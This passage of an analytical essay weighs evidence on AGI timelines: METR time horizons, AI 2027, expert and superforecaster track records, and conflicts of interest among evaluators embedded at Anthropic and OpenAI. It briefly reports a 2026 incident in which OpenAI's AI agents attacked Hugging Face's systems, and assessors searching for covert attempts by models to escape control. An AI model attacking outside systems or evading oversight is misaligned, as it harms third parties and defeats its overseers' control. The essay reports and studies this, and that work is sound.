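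Forecasts of faster-than-exponential growth also depend on the figure that titotal questioned, which is how much easier each doubling is than the last. The METR author points out that changing this number in the AI Futures Project's later model can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. Even perfect measurements of today's models would not determine this number, because it describes models that don't exist yet.

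A forecast about AGI also has to cover work unlike METR's tasks, most of which are self-contained and have clear instructions so that a computer can score them. When METR applied its method to tasks that involve looking at a screen and using a mouse, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Horizons were growing exponentially in other fields too, which supports a forecast of continued progress, but a date predicted for software can't be assumed to apply to other work.

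Even in software, AI's progress on real work may lag behind the forecasts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. He reports that the length of tasks AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's graph would predict. The period is short, and outsiders can't rerun a company's internal work. But forecasts of self-improving AI are about this kind of work, so the comparison deserves more attention than another benchmark score would.

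The METR author explains that turning a time horizon into a prediction of faster research would require measuring how long researchers spend instructing an AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. He suggests using screen recordings or detailed logs from programming tools. Outsiders could get such records of research at the leading laboratories only if the laboratories agreed to share them.

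## How well the experts and critics have predicted AI themselves

Measurements leave so much to a forecaster's judgement that many readers turn to expert opinion instead. A machine-learning professor's view that *AI 2027* is too aggressive deserves more weight if similar professors have predicted AI well in the past. Experts have been making public predictions about AI for over seventy years, and researchers have scored a few of those predictions for accuracy.

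### Public predictions since 1950

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 257 predictions that two SIAI researchers had collected from the literature. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. As he admitted in *AI timeline prediction data*, he included his own 2007 prediction of the year 2207, though he no longer stood by it.

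The experts' predicted dates for AI were often fifty years apart. They were also much like everyone else's, with 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the others putting AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that experts predicted better than other people, and that readers should be much less certain of any predicted date. They had expected this from research on expertise, which shows that experts judge best when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. People who predict the date of AGI usually have to wait decades to find out.

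Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data set didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that showed how people had arrived at their predictions, so they counted AI researchers who relied on intuition as experts and those who gave a model or an argument as non-experts. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a reply with the same title, accepted the correction and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

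Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, also cleaned the data. It removed duplicates, summaries of surveys and entries that were not about general AI, and added some missing predictions, which left 65. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives these median dates for predictions made since 2000:

| Group | Number of people | Median year by which AI is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
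| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

Predicted dates differ with expertise, but the table doesn't show which group's dates are more accurate. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, which could explain the 18-year gap between the predictions of AGI researchers and other AI researchers even if neither group has special knowledge.

People who publish their predictions are also unusual. AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys of similar people, and about half of the surveys gave later dates, typically by around a decade. The six public predictions made before 1980 were all optimistic. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that an early survey of 63 researchers by the AI pioneer Donald Michie found much less optimism. The field's reputation for failed early promises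 therefore comes largely from the few people who made them publicly. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* concludes that predictions about AI are less reliable than many other kinds of prediction but may still be fairly informative.

Critics of AGI forecasts often joke that AGI is always twenty years away, but repeating that estimate isn't necessarily a sign of bad forecasting. Someone who believes that AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will always put the median date 20 years ahead, because 0.966²⁰ is about one half. The chance of seeing no AGI for 60 years would then be one in eight, so the long wait is only moderate evidence against this view.

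### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute began collecting forecasts that it could score later. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts on AI and other dangers and 80 "superforecasters", people who had predicted unusually well in earlier contests on questions that resolve within about two years. Participants made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another. The institute offered money for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

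Their median forecasts for 2100 were far apart, especially on AI:

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.4% |

Four months of discussion hardly changed these figures. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence impartially. It is less puzzling if people look for support for what they already believe when events won't soon show them to be wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

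Some participants blamed the format. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one said that replies often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another wanted calls instead of written threads. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The failure to agree is therefore only weak evidence that better arguments or a better conversation would have persuaded no one.

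The experts were not a random sample of their fields either. About 42% of them had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The way the institute asked its questions may also have affected the answers. In a separate survey, members of the public put the risk of extinction about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than in percentages. An institute employee guessed that the effect would be smaller for the tournament's participants, who had more practice with probabilities.

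### Searching for a question that would change minds

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with people who disagreed even more strongly. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes two groups of 11, one sceptical and one worried. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group were experts recommended by effective altruists, including staff of Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The sceptics gave a 0.12% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the worried group gave 20%.

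Over eight weeks they looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs about the risk as much as possible. There is a mathematical limit to how far an event can raise a sceptic's estimate of the risk. If he now puts the risk at p and the chance of the event at q, his estimate after seeing the event can be at most p/q, because a higher figure would imply that his present estimate should already be above p. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% and the chance of an event at 10% can therefore rise to at most 1.2% if it happens. For an event to raise his estimate to 20%, he must now give it at most a 0.6% chance.

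So a sceptic who cannot name a reasonably likely event that would change their mind may be consistent rather than stubborn. But the limit also means that events up to 2030 can bring the two groups close together only if the sceptics see something they now consider almost impossible, or the worried group becomes far less worried. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*, and its subtitle refers to the limits of this kind of collaboration.

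The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the typical member of the worried group spent 31. In that time, the worried group may not have encountered the best opposing arguments, so we would learn less from their failure to be persuaded than from the sceptics' failure.

### Which side was better at near-term questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. By 2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. MATH is a benchmark of competition mathematics, MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

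| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each outcome favours the experts' picture of AI over the superforecasters' by a likelihood ratio of between 2 and 4. The four outcomes are correlated, because all of them were affected by language models improving faster than either group expected. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65. If the correlation were 0.5, the four would count as 1.6 independent results by the formula for reviewers who think alike, and the combined ratio would be about 5. That is still a good reason to prefer these experts to superforecasters on near-term questions about AI.

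Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, so the experts' better predictions about AI are not a reason to prefer experts in general. Experts on climate technology also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but they were further from the truth. They predicted that green hydrogen would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to be optimistic about their own field, and in AI the optimists happened to be right.

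Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat two simple rules, which were to assume no change and to extend the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast of all participants did much better than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, noted that experts on politics had predicted less accurately than crude extrapolation. It suggested that AI experts might do better if their opinions were averaged and they used the regular trends in their field. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, had also found that experts were overconfident and that models did better than their judgement. An expert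 who dismisses a trend-based forecast should therefore be able to explain why the trend will break, because experts who rely on intuition alone have a poor record.

Forecasters were also too cautious in contests other than the tournament. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt arranged for people to forecast AI performance on MATH and other benchmarks. Performance on MATH ended up at the far edge of what they had thought possible, and they underestimated progress again the following year. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the superforecasters were the furthest off, while Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did best. By the second year machine-learning researchers had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws on the same contests and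 agrees that progress was underestimated, but claims that experts underestimated it even more than forecasters did.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which started in 2025, regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, superforecasters and the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of its forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI laboratories say about superintelligence. The median expert still gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics.

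A critic soon found a mistake in how the institute had presented one result. The panel had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and the institute reported their answers as the probability that experts gave to each. But according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*, the question had asked what share of the panel would eventually choose each description. An expert who is 51% sure that the share will be 30% and one who is 99% sure should both answer 30%, so the answer isn't a probability. The institute revised its report, as comments under its *Introducing LEAP* show. titotal, who had found the bug in the *AI 2027* model, published a full explanation of the error.

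In late 2025 the panel predicted scores on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that this suggested the median expert "is substantially underestimating the progress" of leading AI systems. The institute recruits these experts and publishes their views, so it had no obvious reason to make them look bad.

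The example is weaker evidence than the institute's wording suggests. A commenter on the post points out that GPT-5.2's score came from solving five of only 15 problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% on such problems would solve at least five of 15 about one time in twenty, and many models are tested on each new set. Luck could have contributed, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the experts also underestimated AI performance on other benchmarks.

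The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when a panel surveyed in April and May 2026 expected AGI to arrive. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. AGI here meant a commercial AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour.

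People who quote "2050" usually leave out that the experts gave it as the date by which AGI was 50% likely, assuming it comes before 2100. The median expert thought that assumption 80% likely to hold. Multiplying the two percentages gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, with the chance reaching 50% some time between 2050 and 2065. These figures are approximate because the two medians may come from different people. The same answers also imply a 20% chance by 2039, so an expert with the median view could easily support early precautions.

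The superforecasters, who had been much more cautious than the experts in 2022, now expected an AI with an 80% time horizon of eight hours in 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Both groups may be too late again. They predicted a horizon of about three and a half hours for the end of 2026, and in May METR reported just over three hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Reaching eight hours from there takes about 1.4 doublings. At the rates METR had measured for the 50% horizon, that would take four to nine months, rather than the two to four years the forecasts imply.

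### Scoring AGI groups and sceptics by the same standard

The AI Futures Project graded the predictions that *AI 2027* had made for 2025. It judged that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later put the figure closer to 75%. The scenario had AI taking over coding in early 2027, about 23 months after publication. At 65% to 75% of the predicted pace, that would happen between late 2027 and early 2028. This estimate assumes that the ratio stays constant, although the scenario depends on progress speeding up.

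If the grades are right, this is a much better record than the superforecasters had on AI in 2022. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, but it was far closer to what happened than a forecast of little change would have been. However, the authors graded their own predictions. Grading a story means deciding which sentences count as predictions, how much weight each gets and what half-right means, and forecasters can favour themselves at every step without noticing. Their finding that they had been too fast is fairly credible because it went against their interest. The later increase was in their favour, so it deserves a closer look.

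An outside grader would need to set the list of predictions and their weights before looking at the results. Naam's comparison of *AI 2027* with OpenAI's internal data was an outside check. It was less favorable to the forecast, but it covered only one measure over a few months.

The authors' dates for AGI have moved as well. Correcting the errors in their original model delayed its median by more than two years. In mid-2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that their timelines had become slightly shorter. Forecasters should change their dates in response to evidence, but if outsiders could predict the direction of a change, the authors should have made it earlier. The event they forecast has also changed, from the superhuman coder used in 2025 to an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company might reach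 that point well before it has an AI as good as its best engineer at everything, so subtracting one date from the other doesn't show how far the forecast has moved.

Sceptics rarely publish predictions that are easy to grade. "Language models will never really understand", for example, has no date, and whoever says it can always answer that what AI has just done was not real understanding. Gary Marcus is an exception. He has an unresolved bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks they agreed on.

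Both men deserve credit for staking money on a written list, but the result will be a crude measure of who understood AI better. Marcus wins even if AI manages seven of the ten tasks, which would be astonishing by 2022 standards. Judging some of the tasks, such as writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, also requires taste. Readers will learn more from the results on individual tasks than from who wins the bet.

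The superforecasters of 2022 have the longest scored record of any sceptics, but their record on AI is poor. They gave the Olympiad result a 2.3% chance, and a well-calibrated forecaster should see an outcome that unlikely about once in 43 such predictions. The results on all three benchmarks in the table also surprised them, though less. This is a reason to discount a confident "not soon" from people who rely on the same methods, at least about benchmarks. But it doesn't refute a sceptic like Thorstad, who objects to predictions of unlimited self-improvement rather than predictions of better test scores.

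### From a near-term record to a date for AGI

In the institute's tournament data, the forecasters who were most accurate about 2024 were neither more nor less worried about 2100 than the least accurate, and the correlations were all close to zero. Short-term skill might still matter for long-term questions, but here it gave readers no reason to favour one side. The test was weak, because most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI and the participants differed little in accuracy.

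Waiting for the long-term forecasts to resolve won't settle whether the experts or the superforecasters predicted better. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* asks who will have been right if humanity survives to 2100, the experts, who gave AI extinction a 3% chance, or the superforecasters, who gave it 0.4%. Survival has a probability of 97% on the experts' view and 99.6% on the superforecasters', so it would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03. A reader who thought both views equally likely would raise their confidence in the superforecasters' view from 50% to just under 51%. Extinction would favour the experts by more than 7 to 1, but nobody would be alive to use that evidence.

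Unclear definitions make a date for AGI hard to score even when it has passed. In a large survey of AI researchers in 2023, the median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation. That 69-year gap is hard to explain, so the answers seem to depend heavily on the wording. Even the institute's 2026 post gives two definitions of AGI, with a system better than a professional at the 90th percentile in the main text and one better than the best human performance in a footnote. The panel was also predicting when most of its members would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be years after it does.

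The same set of forecasts can be quoted selectively to support opposite conclusions. Someone who wants to play down AI can cite the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.4% risk of extinction, and someone who wants to raise the alarm can cite how badly they underestimated the Olympiad result. Summaries can also distort forecasts. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complained that an institute's blog post about when AI will forecast better than superforecasters left out the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in that question, but readers can check its complaint against the report.

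Small samples are a further problem for the most specific questions. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey, run with the institute, that asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters what would follow if AI began to automate AI research. Even if the 8 experts were a random sample, a confidence interval of about 93% for the median answer among all such experts would stretch from the second-lowest of the 8 answers to the second-highest.

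The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One of them asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts' view of AI by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters' view by only 1.09 to 1, although many people will probably cite it as proof that those worried about AI were wrong.

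## Who counts as independent

People who judge AGI claims usually have some connection to the groups that make them or to the dispute. Open Philanthropy paid for the 2023 project in which its own staff helped argue that AI was dangerous, and METR works under confidentiality agreements with companies it reviews. A reviewer can refuse a group's money and still rely on it for data. Another can have no ties to the group at all but a long public record of mocking it. So it is more useful to ask several narrow questions than to ask whether a reviewer is independent:

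- Does the reviewer work for the group or own shares in it?
- Who pays for the review, and could the findings affect the payment?
- Who chose the reviewer?
- Who can change the report or stop its publication?
- What can the reviewer see, and can the group take that access away?
- Does the reviewer belong to the same social circle as the people under review?
- Has the reviewer already taken a public position on the claim?

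### Measured effects in other fields

Nobody seems to have measured how much these ties distort verdicts about AGI, but researchers have measured the effect of some of them in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review from the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, pools 75 papers on drugs and medical devices. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other studies, and reported that the product worked 1.27 times as often. Cochrane rates the evidence for the first figure as low quality and for the second as moderate.

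Standard checks of a study's methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies were somewhat better at blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment), but their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. A reader who compares a laboratory's summary with the results in the same report may therefore notice a bias that a check of the methods would miss.

The 1.34 figure alone doesn't show how much to discount a sponsored verdict. Suppose half of all claims are sound, and an unsponsored reviewer favours 70% of the sound ones and 35% of the unsound ones, so a favourable verdict has a likelihood ratio of 2. Sponsorship makes favourable verdicts 1.34 times as common. If it does so equally for both kinds of claim, the rates become 94% and 47%, and the ratio is still 2. If all the extra favourable verdicts go to unsound claims, the rates become 70% and 71%,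 and a favourable verdict is essentially no evidence that a claim is sound. The actual effect is probably between these two cases.

Who chooses the reviewers also affects the verdict. In *Author-suggested reviewers rate manuscripts much more favorably*, Acuna, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) studied 7,965 neuroscience papers submitted to *PLOS ONE* in 2011 and 2012. The journal accepted 89% of papers when the authors had suggested all the reviewers, and 67% when the editor had picked them all. Some of this gap may reflect differences between the papers. When both kinds of reviewer judged the same paper, those suggested by the authors were still more generous, but the difference in scores was only about 60% as large. AIP Publishing's *Integrity in Peer Review* reports a higher acceptance rate for author-chosen panels in more recent data from over 35,000 submissions to 37 journals.

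Reviewers suggested by authors are more favourable even when their comments are published. *Do Author-Suggested Reviewers Rate Submissions More Favorably than Editor-Suggested Reviewers?* (Bornmann and Daniel, 2010) examined 552 papers at a journal that publishes its referees' comments. Reviewers suggested by editors rated papers 30% to 42% less favourably than reviewers suggested by authors did, according to EASE's *Author-suggested reviewers vs editor-suggested reviewers* (2010), a summary for science editors. A group that picks its own reviewers should therefore expect more favourable reviews, even if it picks honest people and publishes their reviews in full. In 2016 the funder picked the reviewers of MIRI's papers, which is one reason to take those reviewers' verdicts seriously.

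Knowing who wrote a paper also affects how reviewers judge it. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) assigned four reviewers to each paper at a web search conference and let only two of them see who had written it. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a positive review by 2.10 for papers from top companies, 1.58 for those from top universities and 1.63 for those by famous authors. The company effect would raise an even chance of a positive review to 68%.

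The comparison is imperfect because reviewers bid for the papers they wanted to review, and those who could see names preferred papers from top institutions. Some may have been enthusiastic about a paper because they already knew the author's work. But two of the three experimenters worked at Google, so they had little reason to want to find a bias towards large companies. This kind of bias probably helps famous laboratories and hurts unknown forecasters. It is hard to remove from reviews of laboratories, since METR can't review a report on Claude without knowing that Anthropic wrote it.

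### OpenAI and FrontierMath

OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI could see all the questions and solutions, except the solutions to a planned set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

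Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's role. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but got permission only in time for December, when OpenAI unveiled its o3 model. Fortune (2025) reported that o3 scored just over 25% in that demonstration, while models such as GPT-4 scored less than 2%. The public therefore learned who had paid for the benchmark at the same time as it learned that the sponsor's model had the best score. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role either. Epoch AI's associate director apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure, but Epoch AI later acknowledged that it could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor.

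None of this shows that o3's score was inflated. Access to the answers is a bigger worry than money, because a company that has them can train a model on them. It can also test many versions of a model and keep the best one, which raises the score without any training on the answers. The 50 reserved problems are a useful safeguard, but they could expose only a large inflation, because a model with a true success rate of 25% would score between about 13% and 37% on a set that size in 95% of tests.

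Epoch AI later announced the many errors in its own benchmark, which is reassuring. Readers in December 2024 did not have that evidence, and they could have judged the score better if they had known from the start who owned the questions.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Even evaluators who take no money from a laboratory need its permission to study unreleased models and internal records. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that a planned two-day visit to OpenAI became six days over three visits. OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after the researchers pointed out gaps.

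The investigators adjusted their report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it, though they stood by their findings. They also admitted that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted the report. Their admission is strong evidence that depending on companies for access affects evaluators, because they had good reason to deny any influence.

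In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". Evaluators quickly published their own terms in a public letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks laboratories not to own evaluators, have other significant business with them or make any reward depend on the findings. It also says evaluators should control their own reports, see what a senior employee doing the same work would see, be able to speak to staff privately, and have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and loss of funding.

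Anthropic's first choice of evaluator did not fit these terms well. On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that the two companies already had a joint business group. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and said in the announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing this client, which a small evaluator might not be, but it still has a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy.

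Control over publication was harder to settle. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". But people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

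Ten days later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun work with employee-like access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, whom it listed in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares four of the arrangements. It draws on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

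| Evaluator | Access | Publication | Other ties to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but not to model architecture or customer data | No veto; METR may publicly dispute redactions | Earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval | Pilot review of the previous report |
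| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models and records | OpenAI may redact confidential material, but not because it is unfavourable | Earlier joint research |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal models, to monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published | OpenAI reportedly considered buying it |

METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to the letter's conditions. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, is less independent. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish after its current review, so it has a reason to avoid offending the company until then. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. A contractor can find real problems, but its work shouldn't count as an independent assessment of OpenAI.

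OpenAI's critics objected most to the limits on whom assessors can talk to. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that Apollo Research may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion with others who approach it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen.

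Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it in some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers can then distinguish a search that found nothing from one that OpenAI restricted.

Employees may be reluctant to talk anyway. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But if their former colleagues believe the two men, OpenAI's assessors will learn less from staff than the written terms suggest.

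All these arrangements are voluntary. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September includes independent evaluation but doesn't say how it should work. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 requires audits, and a company can't cancel a legally required audit when it expects bad news. But a legal requirement doesn't by itself make the auditor independent. If the company still chooses and pays the auditor, the findings on sponsorship and author-suggested referees apply here too.

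### The interests of critics

The same questions apply to critics. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI's new arrangements and disclosed that the magazine's parent organisation had sued OpenAI, which is a reason for caution about its interpretation. For example, it treats "shared" in a phrase about shared standards as a telling sign of dependence, which reads too much into the word. But its point that OpenAI approves which staff the assessors can speak with is correct whatever the magazine's motives, and Apollo's own account supports it.

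Academics may defend a method or an answer of their own. The researchers who rejected the AI-written papers in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues had written papers on the same questions, so they had reason to think their own approach was the right one. A laboratory may win customers by disputing a rival's test score. The evaluators' letter sets sensible conditions, but several signatories run evaluation organisations, which would benefit commercially if laboratories admitted them and protected their funding, as the letter asks.

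A public sceptic such as Gary Marcus would lose some of his reputation if the claims he doubts came true. Suppose a committed sceptic praises 20% of sound claims and 2% of unsound ones, and criticises the rest. His criticism has a likelihood ratio of 0.82, so it should lower a reader's belief that a claim is sound only from 50% to 45%, because he criticises almost everything. His praise has a ratio of 10 and should raise that belief from 50% to 91%. Similarly, an enthusiast's doubts are much more informative than his approval.

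Authors submitting to *PLOS ONE* could name people they did not want as referees, and editors occasionally used them anyway. These referees gave lower scores than the editors' other choices did on the same papers, and the gap was more than three times as large as the one between authors' favourites and editors' choices. Acuna and colleagues had only about 42 papers for this comparison. The unwanted referees may have been prejudiced, but authors may also have tried to avoid the people most likely to find real faults. A group that dismisses a critic as hostile could be trying to avoid valid criticism in the same way.

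A reviewer's interests matter much more when the judgement rests on evidence that outsiders can't see than when readers can check the work themselves, as they could with titotal's critique of *AI 2027*. For its review of Anthropic's report on automated research, METR read five passages that were missing from the public version and asked more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark the conclusions that depend on non-public evidence, and readers most need to know METR's ties when weighing those conclusions.

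### Knowledge and distance

The people who know most about AGI groups often know one another. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt both advised Open Philanthropy on its 2016 review of MIRI. Amodei now runs Anthropic, and Steinhardt runs Transluce, one of OpenAI's four assessors. Steinhardt signed the evaluators' letter, as did Nick Beckstead, who led the 2016 review, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. People who have worked together for a decade are likely to share assumptions and may find it awkward to call a former colleague's work worthless, even if they are honest.

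Some people sympathetic to effective altruism have called for reviewers from outside both that movement and the AI field. They argue that so many effective altruists have careers in AI or money invested in it that outsiders will suspect bias whatever their reviews conclude. The usual reply is that few people outside both groups are qualified, and that someone who has never studied the claim may reject it because it sounds strange.

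That reply has some force, because a biased expert can be more informative than a neutral novice. Suppose a friendly expert approves 90% of sound claims and 45% of unsound ones, while a detached outsider who barely understands the subject approves 55% and 45%. The expert's approval has a likelihood ratio of 2, and the outsider's only 1.2. The expert's disapproval is even stronger evidence, at 5.5 to 1 against the claim, compared with about 1.2 to 1 for the outsider's. But if friendship leads the expert to approve 85% of unsound claims, his approval is weaker evidence than the outsider's.

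Lack of time and money also contributes to the shortage of qualified outsiders. Even Daniel Dewey, who already worked on AI risk, needed about 100 hours to understand MIRI's agenda. An economist or a safety engineer from another industry would probably need longer, and few will spend months on someone else's forecast unpaid. A funder with no stake in the answer could pay reviewers who have never taken a position on AGI.

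Reviewers also become less independent over time. An outsider who spends months inside a laboratory gets to know its staff, comes to rely on their explanations and may want a job there. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, which may reduce the influence of job prospects but not of friendships with staff. A funder could also replace some of the reviewers each year.

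Another safeguard is to have a close reviewer and a distant one judge the same claim, since they are less likely to make the same mistakes. In their letter, the evaluators ask companies to embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree. OpenAI has embedded several, but gave each a different task. Apollo Research looks for covert attempts to escape control, while Transluce spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Readers will therefore seldom see two assessors judge the same question separately.
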